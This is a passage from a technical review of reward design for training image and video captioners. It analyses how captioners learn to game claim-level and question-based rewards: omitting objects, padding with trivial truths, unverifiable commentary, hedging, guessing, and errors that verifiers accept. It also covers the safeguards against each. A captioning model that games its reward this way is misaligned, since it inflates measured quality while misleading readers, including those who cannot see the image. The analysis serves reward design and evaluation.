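| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.24 |

With equal penalties, a wrong guess lowered the reward no more than an omission did, and the captioner guessed freely. Moving to the default penalties removed 0.58 hallucinations per image and added 0.27 missing facts, or roughly two fewer false claims for each additional omission. The next step removed 0.28 and added 0.16, a slightly worse rate of 1.75 to one. The thresholds predict the direction of these changes but not their size, since the second step raised the threshold by only three points.

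The team chose the middle setting as its default. On a separate set of 3,000 images, captions from that run averaged 0.52 more errors than Gemini's, compared with 0.92 more for equal penalties and 0.86 more for the strongest penalties. But the right setting depends on what the captions are for. Someone who can't see the image may prefer the strongest penalties, because they can't notice an invented object. For a search index, a missing object may matter more, because a search for that object won't find the image.

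## How claim-level rewards can be satisfied without a better caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes false and missing claims by severity, but a captioner can avoid these penalties without getting any better at perceiving the image. It can make fewer claims, add claims that are sure to pass, word its claims so that no verifier can reject them, or shift towards mistakes that the verifier tends to miss.

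Developers have responded with two kinds of safeguard. Some correct the measure so that the score includes something it used to ignore. Others penalise a symptom, such as length or the word "possibly", but leave the flaw in the measure, and the captioner can often learn another way to exploit it.

### Naming fewer objects

The simplest claim-level rewards check only which objects a caption names. Nguyen and colleagues tried one based on CHAIR, which measures the share of a caption's objects that are not in the image:

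$$R = 1 - \mathrm{CHAIR}_i$$

This is the precision of the named objects. The shop-front photograph contains two object types that CHAIR recognises, a bicycle and a cat. Caption A names only the bicycle and scores 1.00. Caption B names both but adds a man, so it scores 0.67. The single word "bicycle" would also score 1.00.

The team trained InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, on COCO photographs. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a soft prompt (20 learned vectors placed before the instruction) and a small component that predicts future reward. Even this limited training taught the captioner to exploit the reward by naming few objects. The share of the image's objects that it mentioned fell from 71.3% to 20.6%.

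Their remedy was the Object Consistency Score (OCS), the F1 score of object precision and object recall. Caption A now earns 0.67 and caption B 0.80. The team trained the same model on each reward, with these results in percent:

| Reward | Object precision | Object recall | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| 1 − CHAIR | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
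| OCS | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

Judged only on hallucination, the 1 − CHAIR captioner would rank first by a small margin. A rough conversion gives these counts for every 100 objects in the images: the untrained captioner named about 71 real objects and 27 false ones, the OCS captioner 70 real and five false, and the 1 − CHAIR captioner 21 real and one false. The 1 − CHAIR captioner avoided four more false objects than the OCS captioner by leaving out about 50 more real ones.

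OCS fixes the measure for objects, because leaving out a real object now lowers the score, but it still doesn't score colours, counts or spatial relations. Captions became shorter under OCS too, averaging 81 tokens, down from 110 before training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the captioner removing speculation and redundant detail, which is plausible because object recall hardly changed. But object recall doesn't measure whether the captioner also dropped true details about those objects.

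With a reward for objects alone, a bare list such as "bicycle, cat" would also earn full marks. The team therefore subtracted a penalty at every token for moving away from the original model's word probabilities. This discourages lists because the original model rarely writes them, but nothing in the reward measures whether a caption reads well.

### Writing shorter captions

Adding recall to the reward doesn't always stop captions from shrinking. In *BalCapRL*, Ye and colleagues weighted precision, recall and linguistic quality equally, and in one run they removed the length rule. The average caption from Qwen2.5-VL-3B shrank from 131 to 81 words or tokens (they don't specify which), and DCScore fell from 43.3 to 39.0. They suspect that the captioner was avoiding hallucinations too aggressively. Shorter captions probably also scored higher on precision and linguistic quality, because they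 contain fewer possible errors and the linguistic judge is instructed to penalise unnecessary detail and overloaded sentences.

The length rule compares the caption with the reference. With $\rho$ as the caption's length in tokens divided by the reference's, the linguistic reward becomes

$$\tilde R_l = \begin{cases} R_l & \text{if } \tau_{\text{low}} \le \rho \le \tau_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

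The precision and recall rewards stay as they are, but losing the linguistic score is still a heavy penalty because the training code normalises each reward separately within the group. If seven of eight captions earn 0.9 for language and the eighth falls outside the permitted range, the eighth gets a linguistic advantage of −2.65. But if all eight are too short, they all receive zero, and this part of the reward no longer favours the longer ones. The rule therefore works best when it takes effect before every caption in the group has become too short.

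The team tried several ranges:

| Permitted length, relative to the reference | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained captioner | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| No rule | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| 0 to 3 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
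| 0.5 to 4 | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 54.8 | 75.5 | −72.0 | 355 |
| 0.5 to 6 | 54.5 | 75.8 | −36.7 | 280 |

The lower limit stopped the shrinking. An upper limit alone, in the second trained row, made almost no difference. With the lower limit in place, raising the upper limit from 2 to 3 added two points of DCScore but lowered the score in CapArena's pairwise comparisons by over 40 points. The CapArena figures are noisy, though. The range from 0.5 to 2 has two reported scores, −12.0 and −19.0, with identical DCScores and caption lengths, and the widest range did better than the three before it.

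Ye and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the distance from the permitted range. It reached a similar DCScore (52.7), but captions averaged only 90 in length and CapArena stayed at −33.0.

In these experiments, the length rule improved DCScore more than the recall reward did, although recall is supposed to protect coverage. Removing the recall reward had barely lowered the score. The length rule's lower limit prevents very short captions, but because it counts only tokens, a captioner can easily meet it with padding that adds no important facts, as caption C of the shop front shows.

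*ClaimDiff-RL* gives a neutral reward to captions that show no differences from the reference. This stops a short, vague caption from earning the maximum, but a careful caption that agrees with the reference on every point gets the same neutral reward. If the careful caption added one true detail that the judge listed as a difference, its actor-only reward would rise to 1. The rule therefore gives captioners a small incentive to differ from the reference for its own sake.

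### Padding with trivial truths

Padding works in the opposite direction. A captioner that can't remove its false claims can surround them with true ones. The effect is easy to calculate for the video caption used earlier to explain CuRe, the reward that Gao and colleagues designed. The caption makes 10 claims, of which the video supports 8, and 5 of those match claims in a reference that has 8. Suppose the captioner adds ten true but trivial claims that the reference lacks, all in the same category as the others:

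| | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 8/10 = 0.800 | 18/20 = 0.900 |
| Plain recall | 5/8 = 0.625 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Plain reward (0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall) | 0.748 | 0.818 |
| CuRe precision | 6.5/10 = 0.650 | 11.5/20 = 0.575 |
| CuRe recall | 6.5/9.5 = 0.684 | 6.5/9.5 = 0.684 |
| CuRe reward, before the length penalty | 0.660 | 0.608 |

The padded caption contains the same two false claims and misses the same three reference claims. Plain precision and recall reward it for the padding, while CuRe lowers its score because each extra claim gets only half credit.

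CuRe's recall stays at 0.684 because only three true claims outside the reference can count towards it, one for each reference claim the caption missed. Without this cap all 13 would count, and recall would rise to

$$\frac{5 + 0.5 \times 13}{8 + 0.5 \times 13} = \frac{11.5}{14.5} = 0.793$$

Without the cap, a captioner trained on recall alone could improve its score indefinitely by listing trivia. Under the full reward, the padded caption would score 0.640 without the cap, down from 0.660 before padding, so the half credit in the precision formula is the main deterrent to padding in this example. Gao and colleagues report that captioners may exploit recall by adding correct but redundant details when there is no cap, but their published comparison doesn't include a run without it.

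Even with half credit, an extra true claim lowers a caption's precision only if that precision is already above 0.5. A weaker caption with 10 claims, of which 5 are supported and 3 match the same reference, has a CuRe reward of 0.413. Adding two trivial truths raises the reward to 0.442 because both precision and recall go up. The captioners that make the most mistakes therefore have the most to gain from padding.

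CuRe's length penalty limits how far this can go. With $\rho$ now as the number of claims in the caption divided by the number in the reference, the penalty is

$$\Omega = 0.2 \times \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \rho - 1.5)\big)$$

The 20-claim caption has 2.5 times as many claims as the reference, so it loses the full 0.2 and its reward falls to 0.408. The weaker caption, with two added claims, is exactly at the 1.5 limit and loses nothing. Under plain precision and recall, the same penalty would lower the heavily padded caption's reward from 0.818 to 0.618, so that much padding would no longer raise the reward. But the captioner could still pad up to the limit without penalty.

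CuRe takes a weighted average of precision over categories, so a captioner can also raise its score by adding a safe claim in a new category. Suppose all of a caption's claims are about actions, with a precision of 0.5. The captioner then adds that the scene is in daylight, which the reference also mentions. Actions have a weight of 1.8 and lighting 0.8, so overall precision rises from 0.50 to (0.9 + 0.8)/2.6, or 0.65, even though none of the action claims has improved. CuRe doesn't penalise this directly, though the published results don't show whether captioners learned to do it.

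*ClaimDiff-RL*'s actor-only reward has a similar weakness because it divides the captioner's errors by the number of differences. In the earlier shop-front example, caption B had two false claims among four differences and earned 0.50. If it added ten true trivial details and the judge listed each as a difference, the reward would be

$$1 - \frac{3.2}{1.6 \times 14} = 0.86$$

Whether this works depends on the judge, which might ignore details as minor as the colour of the mortar. The judge's prompt calls for "one or more concrete differences" and doesn't restrict them to important ones. According to the study, the prompt also treats repetition as an error, but the published version contains no such rule.

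There is little evidence of severe padding in the runs. Training on plain claim precision and recall raised event precision on DREAM-1K, which heavy padding with true but unimportant events would have lowered. But padding with colours or lighting would not affect this measure.

### Commentary that no one can check

A captioner can raise its precision by adding statements that are hard to refute, if the verifier accepts them. It is harder for a verifier to refute the claim that a photograph's composition invites quiet reflection than to check whether the photograph shows a man. Suppose a caption makes four visual claims, three of them true, and adds six remarks about mood and composition. If the verifier accepts all six remarks, precision rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

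*BalCapRL* counters this by requiring that a person could point to what a claim describes, a condition it calls pointability. "A red door" passes, while "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" fail. The model that splits captions into claims must still list this commentary, so it stays in the denominator, and the precision of the caption above would fall to 3/10.

Removing the rule had a larger effect than removing any one of the three rewards:

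| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Trained with the pointability rule | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Trained without it | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Without the rule, the trained captioner did worse than the untrained one on all three measures and wrote much longer captions. In the published example, much of its caption for a photograph of three stone blocks is about harmony, tranquillity and the enduring beauty of nature. The length rule was active in this run but didn't prevent the problem, because commentary can fill the permitted length as easily as description. The reward for clear, fluent and coherent writing probably encouraged the commentary too.

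Pointability comes closer to a repair than a length rule does, because it changes which statements count as informative. It would catch new kinds of empty remarks without anyone having to list them. But it also excludes statements that readers would want. The prompt's examples of claims that fail include "happy" and "family", and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may undervalue reasonable inferences. When they turned their reward into an evaluation metric, they relaxed the rule to also accept a claim if someone could point to evidence for it, such as puddles that show a road is wet. The wet pavement in the shop-front photograph clearly passes this relaxed test, but a strict verifier might reject it during training.

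The rule didn't remove all commentary either. The captioner still calls the stone blocks' composition "simple yet striking". If such a remark is only one of 30 claims, it lowers precision by about three points, and the captioner may make up for that with a better linguistic score.

### Hedging

A captioner that cannot reliably tell whether the basket holds two or three loaves can state a number and risk an error, or leave the number out and risk an omission. It can also write "two or three loaves". If the judge accepts that wording as correct, hedging earns a higher expected reward than either alternative whenever the stated number could be wrong.

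*ClaimDiff-RL* has two safeguards against this. The judge's prompt says that an ambiguous claim is an error when the image clearly supports a definite one, but acceptable when the image itself is unclear. This repairs the measure, provided the judge can tell the two situations apart. The training code then multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-0.1 \times \max(0,\ n_{\text{hedges}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

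Here $n_{\text{hedges}}$ is the number of hedging phrases that match a fixed list, and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, one for every full 90 words. The list covers words such as "possibly" and "seems", approximations such as "roughly", choices between two visual claims, and phrases such as "hard to tell". One hedge beyond this allowance lowers the reward by about 10%, and five lower it by about 39%.

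Hedging phrases made up 0.89% of the word count with the penalty and 1.75% without it, or about 1.8 versus 3.5 hedges in a 200-word caption. Captions can contain up to 1.11 hedges per 100 words without being penalized, and the captioner ended up slightly below that limit. The judge's instruction was still in force without the penalty, which suggests that the instruction alone had not removed the incentive to hedge.

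Other measures hardly changed. Adding the penalty to the relative reward lowered hallucinations from 1.60 to 1.52 per image and raised missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. On the separate set of 3,000 images, the captioner's excess errors relative to Gemini's captions grew from 0.52 to 0.68. So the penalty reduced hedging, but there is no sign that it made the captions more accurate overall.

A fixed list of hedging phrases also misses many ways to be vague. The published description of the list doesn't include "likely", which captioners use often. In one sample caption in *BalCapRL*, a captioner trained with a different reward uses it seven times to describe a carved pumpkin. A captioner could also write "several loaves" or "an animal", which are true and contain no hedge. The judge's prompt covers one such case by treating "several Chinese characters" as an error when the text is readable.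 *ClaimDiff-RL* lists hedging that the phrase list misses among the exploits that may remain.

### Making mistakes that the verifier accepts

Short captions and padding can raise a score even if every verdict is right. Wrong verdicts create further opportunities. Let $q$ be the share of a caption's claims that are true. The verifier wrongly rejects a share $b$ of the true claims and wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the false ones. Accepted true claims then make up $q(1-b)$ of the caption and accepted false claims $(1-q)a$, so

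$$\text{measured precision} = q(1-b) + (1-q)a$$

Suppose 80% of a caption's claims are true and the verifier rejects 5% of the true claims. If it accepts 20% of the false ones, measured precision is 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80, which happens to equal the true precision. If it accepts 50% of the false ones, measured precision rises to 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86, even though the caption is no more accurate.

The rate at which the verifier accepts false claims, $a$, can rise even if the verifier doesn't change, because it depends on which false claims the captioner makes. A verifier may reliably reject an invented horse on the pavement but often accept an invented man looking on, because street photographs frequently include bystanders. If training replaces invented horses with invented men, $a$ goes up while the number of false claims stays the same. Readers are worse off, because the new errors are harder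 for them to notice too.

Rearranging the formula shows how much the captioner gains from being more accurate:

$$\text{measured precision} = a + q(1 - a - b)$$

When $a$ is 0.2, each additional point of true precision adds 0.75 points to the score, so gaining six points through accuracy alone would require raising true precision from 80% to 88%. When $a$ is 0.5, each point of true precision adds only 0.45, so the reward for accuracy shrinks as the captioner's errors become more plausible. For some claims, a false statement can even score higher than a true one. If the verifier accepts only 60% of true claims about tiny background details but 70% of claims about invented bystanders, replacing a true detail with an invented bystander raises the expected score.

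CuRe's instruction to answer "uncertain" when in doubt should lower $a$, the rate at which the verifier accepts false claims, but it also raises $b$, the rate at which it rejects true ones. If $a$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and $b$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15, each point of true precision still adds 0.75 points to the score. The stricter verifier gives less reward for plausible inventions, but also for true details that are hard to see. Reducing both errors requires a verifier that is better at telling true claims from false ones.

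Nguyen and colleagues tested how much errors in the check matter by replacing COCO's human object labels with the output of YOLO, a family of automatic object detectors. The table gives the results on COCO's own labels, in percent:

| Source of the object list during training | Hallucinated share of named objects | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 59.1 |
| YOLOv8x | 7.8 | 25.5 |
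| YOLOv11x | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| Human labels | 6.8 | 17.8 |

Training with detectors still achieved more than 80% of the reduction that human labels did. The team counted only detections with a confidence above 0.7, so the detectors probably missed real objects more often than they reported false ones. Missed objects make a captioner too cautious, but they don't reward it for inventing things, as false detections would. The result is therefore reassuring about imperfect checks but less so about lenient ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, training on a lenient verifier lowered the true reward. The difference between the two detectors may be noise, since they are nearly equally accurate and each model comes from a single run.

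*BalCapRL* used GPT-4o-mini to split captions and check claims in most runs. Replacing it with the much stronger GPT-5.4 left the 3B captioner's DCScore at 50.8 and raised the 7B captioner's only from 53.4 to 54.2. The 7B captioner improved more on CaptionQA, from 79.1 to 81.1, and on CapArena, from 28.5 to 41.7. If GPT-4o-mini's mistakes had badly misled the captioners, DCScore would probably have risen more.

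### How the caption is split

Before a verifier can check claims, another step has to split the caption into them. Caption B includes the sentence "The basket on its handlebars holds three loaves of bread", and the nine-claim count treats the contents of the basket as one false claim. A different splitter might list two claims, that the basket holds bread (true) and that there are three loaves (false). Caption B's precision would then rise from 7/9 (0.78) to 8/10 (0.80), even though the caption is the same.

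A captioner can benefit if the splitter consistently divides some kinds of sentence more finely than others. It might learn to put true content into phrases that yield many claims and doubtful content into phrases that yield few. It could also repeat true claims. If caption B mentioned the bicycle's colour two more times in different words and the splitter listed each mention, precision would be 9/11, or 0.82. CuRe allows each reference claim to match only once, so the repetitions can't raise recall by matching it again. They would still earn half credit as true claims outside the reference, unless the splitter removed them.

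The worst splitting error is a missed claim. If the splitter overlooks "and a man looks on" at the end of a long sentence, no verifier will check it. *BalCapRL* prompts the model to extract every assertion, including commentary. Ye and colleagues also switched to GPT-5.4 for their evaluation metric to reduce splitting errors, although GPT-4o-mini did the splitting in their main training runs. A better splitter helps, but the number of claims in a sentence will always depend partly on convention, and so will any reward that divides by that number.

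### True claims that mislead together

Even if a caption is split into claims perfectly and each claim is checked correctly, the evaluator can miss a false impression. For example, a video might show two friends hurrying to catch a train, the man carrying the woman's bag. A caption might read, "A man takes a woman's bag. He runs down the platform. She runs after him." Each claim is true, but most readers would conclude that the man had stolen the bag.

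Recall helps only if the reference contains the missing context, for example that the two arrive together and board the same train. Pointability could make matters worse, because the *BalCapRL* prompt lists relationships among the things nobody can point to. Saying that the two are friends would correct the false impression but lower the caption's precision. The misleading account of the theft can still earn a high linguistic score, because that score rewards smoothness and coherence.

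Checking claims does discourage a related error, inventing causes. In a cartoon example from Gao and colleagues, lines around a sack indicate an impact. The untrained captioner wrote that water was spraying out and that a character was being drenched. The CuRe captioner described the sack, the lines and the character's movements. This description is more faithful, but it leaves more interpretation to the reader. A reward that gives no credit for an uncertain cause encourages this style even when the cause is fairly clear and important to the story.

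A whole-caption judge could in principle detect a misleading combination of claims, because it evaluates them together, as a reader would. But adding such a judge to a claim-level reward would also bring back its biases toward certain lengths and styles, so its weight in the reward would matter.

### Errors and gaps in the reference

Most of these safeguards use a reference to determine what counts as an omission, and often what counts as padding. *BalCapRL* also uses it to set the permitted length. A captioner can therefore raise its reward by learning what the reference writer usually mentions. This is useful if the writer judges well what matters. But if Gemini's captions nearly always mention the lighting, a captioner can earn credit for mentioning it too, even when it isn't important.

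Take again the shop-front reference that misreads the sign as "BAKERS", and suppose the captioner must choose between that and the correct "BAKERY". The outcome depends on when the system consults the image:

- In CuRe, a claim must pass the visual check before it can match the reference. "BAKERS" should therefore earn nothing. "BAKERY" earns only half credit, because it doesn't match the reference's wrong claim.
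- In *ClaimDiff-RL*, "BAKERY" gains from the reference's mistake under the relative reward, as in the earlier example.
- In *BalCapRL*, recall rewards agreement with the reference without checking the image, so "BAKERS" earns recall credit. The precision prompt also lets the verifier check a claim against the reference caption or the image, so the wrong reading may pass there too.

*ClaimDiff-RL* handles this error best, but it depends on the reference in another way. According to the paper, the judge is less likely to examine something the reference omits. An invented man should still appear as a difference, because only one caption mentions him, but if both captions leave out an important fact, the judge has nothing to compare.

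Object labels have the same limitation. A captioner trained on OCS with COCO's 80 object types could invent a lamp post without lowering its reward. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using detectors that aren't limited to a fixed list of objects. For Visual Genome, which has more objects per image, they combined the dataset's labels with objects taken from written descriptions. Training on this data reduced the share of objects that were hallucinated from 22.3% to 15.6%, a relative drop of 30%. The relative drop on COCO was 74%, though the two datasets use different versions of the metric.

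## Rewards from answering questions about the image

Claim-level rewards check what a caption states, and most need a reference caption to find what it leaves out. Another family of rewards measures a caption's usefulness by how well someone who can't see the image could answer questions about it from the caption alone. This requires questions and a language model to answer them, but no reference caption or grade.

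Usefulness overlaps with faithfulness, but a more useful caption can be less faithful. Caption A of the shop front ("A red bicycle leans against a brick wall") is entirely faithful but answers few questions. Caption B answers many more, despite its third loaf and invented man. A false claim always makes a caption less faithful, but makes it less useful only to readers who need that fact.

### How CapRL turns questions into a reward

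Xing and colleagues built CapRL on this idea. The first two steps happen once, before training, and the other three happen for every group of captions:

1. Writing: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, looks at each image and writes five multiple-choice questions with four options each.
2. Filtering: the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers every question four times with the image and four times without it. A question stays only if the model is usually right with the image and usually wrong without it.
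3. Captioning: the captioner describes the image without seeing the questions.
4. Answering: a text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the caption and a question, with the options in random order, and picks one.
5. Scoring: a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward is the average over $N$ questions drawn from the image's set:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_j \text{ is correct}]$$

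The filter removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or from their wording, because any caption would earn credit for them. A captioner that Xing and colleagues trained on 20,000 rejected examples scored about 1.1 points lower on average than one trained on accepted examples.

The filter uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that CapRL goes on to train, so the surviving questions mostly concern things the captioner can already recognise when asked. The reward therefore probably does more to make the captioner mention those things than to improve its visual recognition.

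Shuffling the options matters because language models tend to favour certain positions. With one answer per caption, the trained captioner averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for four answers and 48.3 for eight. The number of different questions mattered less. In a run on 20,000 images, a single question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions raised it to 48.5. One question can produce most of the gain because the captioner writes without seeing it, so training rewards captions that cover anything a question might ask about.

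Suppose the shop front has four questions, about the colour of the bicycle, the word on the sign, the animal under the bicycle and the number of loaves. If the reader guesses whenever the caption doesn't help, the expected rewards are:

| Caption | Result | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, short and true | 1 right, 3 guesses | 0.44 |
| B, with the man and the third loaf | 3 right, 1 wrong | 0.75 |
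| B without the man | 3 right, 1 wrong | 0.75 |
| B with the man and two loaves | 4 right | 1.00 |
| C, true but padded | 1 right, 3 guesses | 0.44 |

Correcting the number of loaves raises the reward by a quarter, while removing the man changes nothing.

### A test with the same form as the reward

Training with CapRL raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on Prism from 39.9 to 48.3, matching Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has 24 times as many parameters. The better of the team's two captioners trained with a judge reached 42.5.

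| Captioner | ChartQA | InfoVQA | CharXiv | MMStar | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 65.6 | 40.2 | 21.8 | 46.4 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 32.4 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 80.2 | 60.8 | 30.7 | 55.0 | 34.1 | 39.9 | 48.3 |

About two thirds of the total gain came from the four benchmarks on charts and infographics, where a caption helps by copying out labels and numbers. The larger model still scored higher on the benchmarks covering mathematics and college-level subjects.

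Prism has the same form as the reward, since in both a text-only model answers questions from the caption. That model is also nearly the same, because Xing and colleagues ran Prism with a fine-tuned version of the one that answered the questions in training. The benchmarks' questions have a different source from the training questions, so the captioner can't have done well by learning the training questions. The result is good evidence that its captions contain more of the information people ask about. It is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because Prism, like the reward, misses false claims that no question asks about.

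### How hard the reward is to hack

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), who extend the method to video in *CapRL++*, call this right-or-wrong signal "hard-to-hack". That is a fair description where style is concerned. Polish and self-praise can sway a judge, but they don't raise this reward unless they change an answer, and caption C, with its padding, scores the same as caption A.

False claims that no question tests also go unpenalized. An image has at most five questions, while a long caption may make 40 claims, so at least 35 go unchecked even if every question tests a different claim. Questions are especially likely to miss invented objects because they are written from the photograph, not the caption. If a caption adds a man to a photograph of a cat, there may be a question about the cat, but there is no reason for one about what the man is wearing. A question about the number of people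 would reveal the error, but the set may not include one.

One of CapRL's published captions describes a couple on a garden bench. It identifies some plants as green onions or garlic chives and gives a likely Latin species name, and it calls the woman's dress emerald green in one sentence and greenish-blue in another. The plant identification can lower the reward only if one of the questions is about those plants.

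The reward can also encourage guessing on details that questions do test. Suppose a question has $k$ options and the captioner's best guess at the answer is right with probability $p$. If the caption leaves the detail out, the reader picks at random and earns $1/k$ on average. If the caption states the guess, the reader follows it and earns $p$. Stating it therefore pays whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{k}$$

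With four answer options, stating a guess raises the expected reward if the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the bicycle's handlebars hide part of the basket, the captioner might give a 40% chance to three loaves, 35% to two and 25% to four. Writing "three loaves" would then earn 0.40 on average, compared with 0.25 for not giving a number. Over 100 such photographs, guessing would be expected to produce 15 more right answers and 60 false claims.

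Hedging doesn't help the captioner here. A reader told "two or three loaves" has to pick one number and is right 37.5% of the time, slightly less often than a reader told "three".

The 25% threshold assumes that the wrong guess is one of the options. If it isn't, the reader may ignore it and pick at random, so the mistake isn't penalized. When this happens for half of all wrong guesses, the threshold falls to about 14%, compared with 45% in the CuRe example and 22% with *ClaimDiff-RL*'s default penalties.

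A different scoring rule changes the incentive. With four options, the thresholds are:

| Scoring rule | Detail left out earns | Stated guess earns on average | Stating it pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader must choose an option | 0.25 | $p$ | $p$ > 25% |
| Reader may decline, for no credit | 0 | $p$ | $p$ > 0 |
| Reader may decline, for 0.30 (as in CaptionQA) | 0.30 | $p$ | $p$ > 30% |
| Right +1, declined 0, wrong −1 | 0 | $2p - 1$ | $p$ > 50% |

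CapRL may be closer to the second row than to the first. The worked examples in its answering prompt include a fifth option, that the caption doesn't contain the answer, and a reader who picks it earns nothing. But the prompt for writing questions produces only four options, so it isn't clear whether the fifth appears in training. If it does, a caption earns more on average by including even a very poor guess than by leaving the detail out.

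However, wrong assertions do lose reward when a question tests them. If the caption says three loaves and the answer is two, it gets 0, less than the 0.25 it would have averaged by leaving the number out. Better perception raises the expected reward by as much as it raises $p$, so an increase from 40% to 60% adds 0.20. The filter also helps because it keeps questions that the starting model could usually answer from the image. The captioner's chance of being right on them is therefore often far above 25%, and the reward mostly encourages it to state details it is likely to get right.

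This reply applies only to the kinds of detail that questions usually ask about. A captioner that has learned to be specific isn't penalized for errors in other details. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots a training run that fits this pattern, in which the captions' correctness dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. The paper attributes the drop to invented details that the questions didn't cover. That explanation is consistent with the argument, although the curves alone can't rule out other causes. CapRL's captioner also scored slightly worse than its starting model on *CCCaption*'s hallucination measure.

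### Timestamps and length in video captions

The video version of the method, CapRL++, needs questions about time as well as content. Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash write them for about 20,000 clips, most under 30 seconds long. Some questions ask for general details, such as what a woman holds in her left hand. Others ask when something happens, such as when a man first opens a blue door, and these can't be answered from a caption without timestamps.

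CapRL++ adds two terms to the share of right answers:

$$R = R_{\text{answers}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{length}}$$

Half of the format term is the share of time ranges that are valid, meaning that they don't end before they start. The other half is all or nothing, and depends on whether the ranges appear in chronological order. A caption with four ranges in order, one of them invalid, scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.875. Only the questions can show that the times are wrong, because the format term doesn't compare them with the video. Invented times get full marks for format if the ranges are valid and in order.

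The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, then falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Without it, captions kept growing during training until the length limit cut off more than 30% of them. The paper attributes this growth to longer captions covering more of the possible answers. The guessing calculation also predicts it, since every extra detail has some chance of raising the reward and rarely lowers it.

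The team therefore needed a safeguard against reward hacking even with a signal it describes as hard to hack. With the length term, caption length stabilized, performance on video benchmarks stayed about the same, and generating captions during training became about 9% faster. But the term doesn't address the cause of the excess length, and it penalizes only captions longer than 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words.

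Training has two stages, first on images and then on video. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged 20.7 on three video benchmarks. Training on images alone raised this to 21.7, video alone to 25.0, and images followed by video to 26.1. The two-stage captioner also did best on images, at 50.3, compared with 49.3 for either kind of training alone.

The main video results again come from Prism. TimeLens-Bench tests whether the reader can tell from the caption when an event happens.

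| Captioner | Video-MME | MMVU | MVBench | TimeLens-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 | 10.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with a judge | 56.5 | 47.1 | 57.0 | 18.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with CapRL++ | 59.4 | 48.5 | 60.7 | 21.4 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, untrained | 56.7 | 51.0 | 59.5 | 16.9 | 46.0 |

The trained 4B captioner beat a model almost 60 times its size. More than two fifths of its gain came from TimeLens-Bench, the benchmark closest to the new questions about time. The captioner also improved on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, although it had trained on short clips. But on DREAM-1K, its event precision fell from 89.4 to 82.3 as recall rose, as one would expect from a reward that does little to discourage uncertain details.

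### Adding a check on what the caption states

CCCaption tries to close this gap by combining a question-based reward with a claim-level one. Tang and colleagues call these rewards completeness and correctness, which correspond to claim recall and claim precision.

Completeness is again the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the caption. CapRL took its questions from a single model, which may repeatedly miss the same things, so CCCaption uses four and prompts each for questions that don't repeat earlier ones. This produces about ten questions for each of 44,000 images. An algorithm replaces questions until the set is diverse enough, but it measures diversity by how much the similarity between pairs of questions varies. This is a strange choice, because a set of questions that were all equally unrelated to one another would score zero.

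During training, the system favours questions that can be answered from some captions in a group but not others, because a question that can be answered from every caption doesn't distinguish between them. Training with the full question set raised the average on four Prism benchmarks from 43.25 to 45.94, compared with 44.07 for questions written by CapRL's method.

To check correctness, a model breaks the caption into at most five short sub-captions, and a verifier compares each with the image. Five sub-captions can't cover all the claims in a long caption, so some errors can go unchecked. The verifier is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the captioner starts from, so it may well accept the captioner's mistakes.

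Its prompt, which Tang and colleagues print in their supplement, is also inconsistent. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the prompt includes examples for a picture of a brown dog running on grass. Calling the dog black earns a 2, while "A small brown dog ran freely across the grass" earns a 1. Tang and colleagues also confirm in the supplement that the model answering the completeness questions must choose A, B, C or D, so the 25% threshold for guessing applies directly to that half of the reward.

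The combined reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{completeness}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correctness}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

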